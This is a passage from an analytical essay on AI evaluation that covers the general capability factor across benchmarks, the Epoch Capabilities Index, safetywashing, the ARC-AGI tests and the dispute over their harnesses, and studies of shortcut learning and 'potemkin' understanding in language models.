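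Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had results on all five core tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The first principal component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in human test batteries.

Part of that arises because newer models tend to score higher on every test, which makes any two tests correlate. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the variation. A model that scored above the trend in mathematics usually did so in science and coding too.

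| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Explained by largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 34 | Factor analysis | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 | Principal components | About 80% |
| Kearns, ordinary model | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
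| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

The three-test example shows why the figures in the last column aren't strictly comparable, but none of these studies found tests unrelated to one another.

Krakauer's title refers to a further claim, that the general factor has been weakening as developers build specialised reasoning models. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four later ones. The last figure means very little, because four models with unrelated scores on four tests would typically give a first component of around 60%. Krakauer concedes that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. Test saturation could also explain the decline. Once every leading model scores about 95% on GSM8K, the remaining differences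 are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other tests.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the subtraction alone could produce such an average. The five tests have nearly equal weight on the component, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, so hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work may be partly separate skills.

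Epoch AI's correlations also suggest a large common part and a smaller specific one. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If we ignore format and use the same arithmetic as in the earlier four-test example, something common to all the tests would account for about 68% of the variation and the named subject for about 11%, so there is some discriminant evidence, but not much.

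### A factor across models and a faculty inside one

Among laptops on sale, processor speed, memory, storage and screen quality correlate. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, and a buyer could use it to predict one specification from the others. No laptop contains a "general quality" component. The correlations arise because manufacturers put better parts of every kind into more expensive machines.

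A general factor in benchmark scores likewise describes differences between models. If every model had the same excellent faculty of reasoning, it would produce no correlations between scores, because it wouldn't vary from model to model. A strong factor could also appear among models that have nothing like a single faculty, if some companies spend more than others on data and training for every subject.

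Relatedness between models makes this worse. Factor analysis treats each model as a separate draw from a population, like people picked at random. Suppose a sample contains 50 versions of one company's model and 50 of another's. Within each group, mathematics and reading scores are completely unrelated. But the second company is better at both, by three times the spread within a group. Across all 100 models, the correlation between mathematics and reading is then

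(3²/4) / (1 + 3²/4) = 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 0.69

That is as high as many of the correlations in real data, and it rests on a single difference between two companies.

Krakauer lists several ways real models resemble this example. Developers build each model to improve on the last. They train on overlapping collections of internet text, so the same gaps and strengths recur. They also know which benchmarks people will use and work on all of them at once. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. This could instead lower the correlations between scores among released models, since a model that is weak in one subject can pass those tests only by being strong in another.

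Training experiments could distinguish these explanations better than larger tables of scores. If a single faculty with the loadings in the first example produced the scores, training that improved it by one standard deviation should raise mathematics by 0.9 standard deviations, coding by 0.8 and reading by 0.7, even without reading exercises. If the correlations came from companies' spending, training on mathematics would improve mathematics and perhaps closely related skills, but not reading. Kearns suggests a more direct approach, altering the model circuits that researchers have linked to an ability and seeing which scores change.

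### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever the general factor is, a single score for it is useful for comparing models from different years. A test that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy for those of 2026, and few old models have scores on the new tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded that paper and members of its safety team helped write it, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index.

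The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

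Scores from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 50% on one and 27% on the other. By the formula, the second benchmark is 10 points more difficult than the first. Another model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark must then be 10 points more capable than the first model, even if it was never tested on the easier one. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of uncertainty for each. It uses only benchmark scores and no information about size, date or developer.

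Epoch AI set the scale's units arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Zero on this scale has no meaning, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. On this scale, Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimated a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

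The five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra matters more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI gives WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles the same difficulty, 145.4, but assigns them slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Its formula predicts scores of 91% and 87% for the two models on WeirdML, but over 99% for both on ARC-AGI.

The formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9%. With a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points above. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of 99.9% affects the index. Epoch AI limits the problem by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

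The shape of the curve also affects claims about how fast models are improving. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years in its data as over the two years before. It dated the acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, which could change the size of the acceleration without changing how the models rank.

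The ECI can't serve as evidence for a single general ability, because the formula assumes one. A model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark in the index, so the formula can't represent one model being better at mathematics and another at programming. Real models do differ in this way. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports separate indices for the two subjects, from before a recent change of method. GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra's two subject scores were six points apart, a larger gap than the one between the last two record holders on the overall index.

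A second index suggests that the choice of tests can affect a close ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, but it gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 59 and GPT-6 Astra about 57, whereas Epoch AI thought Astra was probably the more capable of the two. The choice of index hardly matters for large differences, such as the one between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, but when models are only two or three points apart, a buyer would do better to look at tests of the work they want done.

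### Safety tests that follow general capability

If one factor underlies scores on most benchmarks, it may also underlie scores on benchmarks meant to measure something else. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used the first principal component of many models' results on ordinary capability tests to give each model a single score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks followed it. Many correlated closely with both this score and the computing power used in training, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Other safety benchmarks had little connection with general capability.

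This failure of discriminant evidence has practical consequences. Suppose a safety benchmark correlates at 0.8 with general capability, and a company's new model is one standard deviation more capable than its old one. The safety score should rise by 0.8 standard deviations even if nobody worked on safety. If it rises by 0.9, only the last 0.1 needs another explanation. Announcing the whole rise as progress in safety would be "safetywashing", whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone.

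A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. More knowledgeable models may repeat fewer falsehoods, and users benefit from that whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues were concerned with where research effort goes. If ordinary progress will improve a score anyway, safety researchers can contribute more by working on problems that such progress doesn't affect or makes worse, and they need benchmarks they can use to distinguish those problems from the rest.

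## Whether models can master unfamiliar problems: the ARC tests

Most of the tests behind the general factor contain familiar kinds of problem that developers can train for. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that high scores on such tests are poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. A program that has played millions of games of chess against itself may beat every human player and still be unable to learn a simple card game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Efficiency matters because brute force without intelligence could solve any task if resources were unlimited, as Case and Danger (2026) point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

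Chollet's measure compares systems over a chosen range of tasks, called the scope. Prior knowledge, P, is the part of a task's solution that the system already had before it started. Experience, E, is the relevant new information it received while practising. The difficulty of generalisation, G, is how far the solution goes beyond the practice material. G is 0 if the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also solves the task, and close to 1 if the examples reveal almost nothing of the solution. All three are fractions of the information in the solution. For systems that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version of the formula is

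intelligence = average over the scope of G / (P + E)

Suppose two systems with a P of 0.2 both learn to solve a task with a G of 0.6. One needs little practice (E = 0.1) and the other needs a lot (E = 0.7). The first gets 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and the second gets 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67, so the first is three times as intelligent by this measure, though both would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because G depends on the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that program. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), is a practical substitute. It keeps experience low by giving every puzzle a new rule and only a few examples, and it keeps prior knowledge roughly equal by relying on ideas that almost everyone has. This works well for comparing people, but outsiders rarely know how much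 relevant material was in a language model's training data. A high ARC score can show that the model solved problems with a large G, but not how efficiently it did so, because efficiency also depends on P + E, which remains unknown.

### A small grid puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours.

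```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
1 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 0     4 0 5     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 2 0  →  0 0 0     0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     1 0 0     0 0 3     0 2 3     4 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The 1 and the 2 drop to the bottom row, and the 3 is already there, so coloured cells seem to fall. In the test grid, the 5 falls to the bottom and the upper 4 falls until it lands on the lower one. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0, 4 0 0 and 4 0 5.

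A different rule also fits both examples: copy each colour into the bottom row of its column and clear everything else. That rule would leave only one 4. People choose the first rule because they assume that objects are solid and don't vanish. Chollet calls such assumptions core knowledge.

Real puzzles use larger grids and, according to Case and Danger, have two to six examples. No two puzzles share a rule, and the median attempt takes a person 2.3 minutes.

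### How the first two versions fell

| Version | Launched | What the solver must do | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a new rule from a few grids | Two testers scored 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Infer several rules that work together | At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn the rules and goal of a game by playing it | Median number of actions among people who finished a level |

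GPT-3 solved none of the first version's puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the usual cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but in Chollet's terms it counts as experience. His formula has no term for computing power, so it doesn't account for how much more was used to gain the extra 12 points.

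By November 2026, the first version of the ARC test could no longer distinguish between leading models. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten entries from three companies have the same score, 98.5%. The answer key may be ambiguous or wrong for the few remaining problems.

People don't necessarily do that well. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online post, cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. The human baseline for the second version also describes a group, with about nine or ten people trying each puzzle. If each of ten people had a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two would succeed 99% of the time, so a panel can solve nearly every puzzle even if its typical member fails half of them. A model that scores 70% on the second version may therefore do better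 than most people, even though the human baseline is often given as 100%.

For the second version, ARC Prize removed puzzles that brute force could solve and combined two or more rules in most of the others. In its annual competition, teams submit programs that run offline on limited hardware against a secret set of puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24.03% that year, at about $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30.

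A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% target (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Commercial models had passed that target earlier. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

Some of this progress came from practice. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model's written reasoning correctly matched digits to ARC's colours, though the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. It concluded that models could "overfit" even secret puzzles if these were too similar to the public ones, but it could not tell how much overfitting had helped or whether developers had done it deliberately. The models still had to infer each new rule rather than recite answers, but they already knew the format, which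 makes a high score weaker evidence of efficient learning.

### Games without instructions

In the third version, an agent plays games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what its actions do or how to win. It has up to seven actions, such as moving in a direction or clicking a cell, and each game has several levels. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one game, FT09, in which small patterned tiles indicate which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A player has to discover this by clicking and watching what changes.

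ARC Prize made 135 games by hand to test how well an agent explores, models what it sees, works out a goal and plans. It published 25 of them. The score depends on the number of actions an agent takes, because an agent that tries everything may eventually finish a level without learning much from each move. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. Later levels count for more of the score.

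The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished. Half of those people needed more actions, and others never finished, so typical players score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

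When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. Later that spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and found that the models sometimes identified what an action did without inferring a general rule, or mistook a game for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. In one game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. That error left it stuck on the second level, which required it to match shapes and push them. Using several levels helps because a model is less likely to pass all of them with a lucky misreading.

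The games in the third version test something that the grid puzzles in the second don't. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 score much the same on the puzzles, 81.7% and 83.9%, but they score 2.6% and 72.4% on the games. This is useful discriminant evidence, although ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for each score, and different harnesses could account for some of the gap.

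### The dispute over the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games in July 2026. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's engineers found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

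OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from turn to turn and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing about a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5's figure appears in the same list as Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games, and Sol did better on the public games than on the hidden ones even in the official harness. If the changes raised Sol's score on the hidden games by the same proportion, it would have scored about 22% there, behind Opus 5.

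When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the hidden games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
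| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

Astra used few actions, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817. That is about $171 per game if the run covered all 110 unpublished games, and more if it covered fewer. By comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

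Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) objects in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that these scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the better measure depends partly on whether memory between moves belongs to the ability or to the test conditions.

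ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that memory is part of the ability being tested. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model decides what to write down. Someone learning an unfamiliar job also has to judge what will matter later, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under these conditions. A common interface also means that no company's model gets special help. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with this harness, which shows that the task is possible.

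OpenAI treats memory as a test condition. It trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning, and its products run them that way. The standard harness removes the reasoning after each move, so the model has to work in a way it was never trained for and that few users will encounter. On this account, the harness adds construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that don't come from the ability being tested.

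For comparisons with people, OpenAI has the better argument. The people who set the human baseline could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. A fair human equivalent of the standard harness would be a relay in which a new player takes over after every action, with only the previous players' notes. If people still played nearly as well, the harness would be testing an ordinary part of learning, but if their scores collapsed, it would mostly be testing how well a player manages without remembering earlier thoughts.

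The scores at different levels of reasoning effort support the same conclusion. Changing the effort level changes Astra's score by about 3 points with the adapter and by up to 45 points in the standard harness. More effort didn't always help in the standard harness, where Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. One likely explanation is that the model uses much of the extra reasoning in the standard harness to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

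Choosing a harness is harder when the goal is to compare companies. Every model gets the same interface, but the score of a model that relies heavily on retained reasoning falls more than that of a model that writes good notes. The order of the leading models changes with the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
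| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first column and the Astra and Gemini scores in the second are from Faisal. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's results page and is presumably an adapter score, because it is far above the standard one. With the adapters, all three models score near the maximum, so the differences between them hardly matter. A buyer whose software discards a model's reasoning between steps would learn more from the first column.

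The Decoder reports that Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by saying that a harness is off limits if it was built for the benchmark or includes knowledge of the format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Chollet's rule excludes some high scores on the public games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.5 write each game's rules as a Python program, check the program against its observations and use it to plan. GPT-5.5 scored 58.1%, and the harness contained no code or prompts for particular games. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a harness of this kind raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, partly by using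 the second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

Access to code doesn't account for all of that. *Schema* (2026), the paper on Zeng and colleagues' system, reports that the system scored 34 to 41 points higher than ordinary coding harnesses in which the same models could already run programs and keep notes. The models of mid-2026 could evidently learn most of the public games, but, unlike GPT-6 Astra, they needed people to set up a process for forming and testing theories.

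### Search programs, small networks and engineered agents

Chollet designed ARC to detect a general ability, but narrow systems can also score points on it. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It makes random changes to short candidate programs, keeps the versions that best compress the examples, and guides its search with hand-written detectors for core concepts. For the falling-cells puzzle, it would favour a short instruction like "move each coloured cell down until something blocks it" over a list of every cell's old and new position.

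AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC's second version, and each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger then combined it with the neural program that won in 2025 with 24.03%, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two programs must have solved partly different puzzles. Case and Danger conclude that symbolic reasoning alone can show some fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new kinds of problem efficiently.

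Chollet's formula gives some support to that conclusion, because the program learns each rule from a few examples and its built-in concepts resemble those that people bring to the test. But its designers knew what ARC puzzles look like when they chose those concepts, so they had done some of the generalising themselves before the program ran.

Small neural networks that learn only from ARC puzzles do best on the first version. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its answer, has 7 million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in many language models. It scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the second. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. It starts afresh on each puzzle and looks for the most compact description of the examples. It solved 20% of the first version. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that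 was trained from scratch in an hour and a half and scored 7% on the second version. Larger networks have since done better. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69%.

Vakde says this is possible because every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the practice puzzles. The rules are new, but they combine a limited stock of ideas. ARC's scope is therefore much narrower than "unfamiliar problems" in general.

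*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry at the other extreme. The system uses an open Chinese language model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on competition hardware. On the grid puzzles, several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent reviews their solutions. On the games, each agent tries short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable code. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

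This resembles Chollet's original worry that developers can supply the skill. Frieder's agents did not train on the test games, so they had to learn each one as they played, but Frieder had designed the method they used to investigate the games. One can credit the whole system with learning unfamiliar games without crediting the language model inside it with the same ability. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studies a compressed version of the same model, adds that completing a level doesn't show that the agent's rule will work for what comes next.

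ARC can still be informative about general systems, just as an arithmetic test can be informative about a pupil even though a calculator beats people at arithmetic. But because narrow solvers can also do well on ARC, a score alone doesn't show general ability. The case for general ability is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, because it also solves research problems in physics and its adapter wasn't built for the games. The case would be stronger still if outsiders knew how many similar games OpenAI had used in training. ARC Prize argues that the hidden games can't be memorised, but its findings about Gemini and the grid puzzles show that keeping a test set secret doesn't prevent training on similar material.

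### What would settle the question

Chollet does not think that beating these tests means AGI has arrived. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". ARC Prize's article on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, takes the same position. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra a step change and real progress towards generalisation, but points out that the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals. Faisal reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

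Models have beaten each version of ARC faster than the one before. The first lasted about five years, until o3's result; the second lasted at most 15 months, until a commercial model passed 85%; and the third lasted just over five months. Growing general ability would explain this, but so would more money and attention, since by 2025 all the leading developers were reporting ARC scores and had a reason to prepare for the tests.

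Chollet's criterion can't easily separate these explanations. Designers who look for tasks that current models fail will find some as long as any exist, so a new version is almost guaranteed to start with low scores. A low score at release shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is compared with everything the models can already do. A high score several months later comes after developers have seen the format.

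A better test would use models finalized before anyone outside the design team had seen an example. The designers would choose tasks that ordinary people can learn, without first checking which ones AI fails. Models would run with their usual memory settings, and people would take the same tasks under matching conditions. If models reached the human median on the first day, practice on the format could not explain their scores. If they fell far short but caught up after training on a few dozen public examples, the number of examples they needed would be a rough measure of the experience in Chollet's formula. Comparing that number across generations of models would be closer to what he set out to measure in 2019 than any score on the finished test.

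## Whether correct answers show a grasp of the concept

A solver can get an ARC puzzle right without finding the rule the puzzle's designer intended, because a different rule may produce the same grid. Researchers call a pattern a "shortcut" if it gives right answers on a test without the intended rule, but stops working once someone changes the questions to remove the pattern. To detect a shortcut, they need questions on which it and the intended rule lead to different answers.

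### Judging sentences by their words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models rely on shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor." A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. That assumption gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge," which has the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

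The shortcut usually gives the right answer in MNLI, the training set. Where it applies, it is right in 2,158 examples and wrong in 261, or about 89% of the time. The new test, HANS, has equal numbers of examples where the shortcut works and where it fails. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, was almost always right on HANS when the shortcut worked. When the shortcut failed, BERT scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and it was wrong on every question where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. A model that was guessing because the sentences were hard would have scored near 50% on both kinds.

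Online workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so word overlap can't explain their mistakes. This difference between BERT and people appears in the pattern of errors but would not be clear from total scores alone.

When the team added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI. BERT could evidently learn the distinction, but the original examples rarely required it. In a further experiment, the added pairs included passive sentences only where the conclusion didn't follow. BERT then got every passive sentence wrong where the conclusion did follow, so it may have learned a new shortcut in place of the old one.

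### Answers that are unlikely text

Training to predict text can also make a model favour probable answers on tasks where probability is irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did worse with a shift of 12 places than with the far more common shift of 13. It decoded one message in the rarer cipher, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

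A year later, the follow-up *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did almost as well on rare versions of several tasks as on common ones. It formed 99.9% of acronyms correctly from the second letters of words, compared with 100% from the first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

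A score of 47% is consistent with o1-preview having learned the rule. The sentence about planning has 42 letters. If one wrong letter makes the answer wrong, a model that decodes each letter correctly 98.2% of the time would score 47%, and one with 99.8% accuracy per letter would score 92%. The errors could come from occasionally writing a likely word that doesn't match the decoded letters. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse differs too much from the original for a few such errors to explain it.

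### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can be good evidence that someone understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and a well-chosen question can rule these out.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku, poems with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three short lines make a haiku. The table shows how each person would answer "Is this a haiku?" about two poems.

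| Interpretation | 5-8-5 poem about snow | 5-7-5 poem about the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes |
| The middle line has eight syllables | Yes | No |
| Any three short lines will do | Yes | Yes |
| Correct, except for poems about the sea | No | No |

The snow poem is enough to test whether people understand haiku, because only people with the correct interpretation answer "no". But a model might have the strange interpretation in the last row, which also gives the answer "no" but is wrong about haiku.

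Mancoridis and colleagues write an interpretation as a function f, which gives 1 for every valid use of the concept and 0 for every invalid one. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every f in F_h,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand a concept. It is also a valid test for models if they can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but applies the concept incorrectly elsewhere.

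To look for potemkins, the team used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. Economics students wrote the game theory examples for the classification task, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for psychological biases.

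The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. The table shows the share of wrong answers instead.

| Model | Published classification rate | Wrong classifications | Wrong examples written | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
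| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

These failures show that a good definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. A model could fail in this way and still have the concept, because using it also takes other skills. For example, a language model receives tokens instead of sounds, so it might know what ABAB means and still misjudge which words rhyme. The claim that people wouldn't fail in the same way rests on examples and a qualitative judgement, not a comparison of scores.

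A definition is also an easy keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until the student had used it a few times. They simulated keystones that also required correct classifications, and found only modest improvement. But a model then had to answer ten more questions correctly to count as understanding the concept. Someone who answers 90% of questions correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

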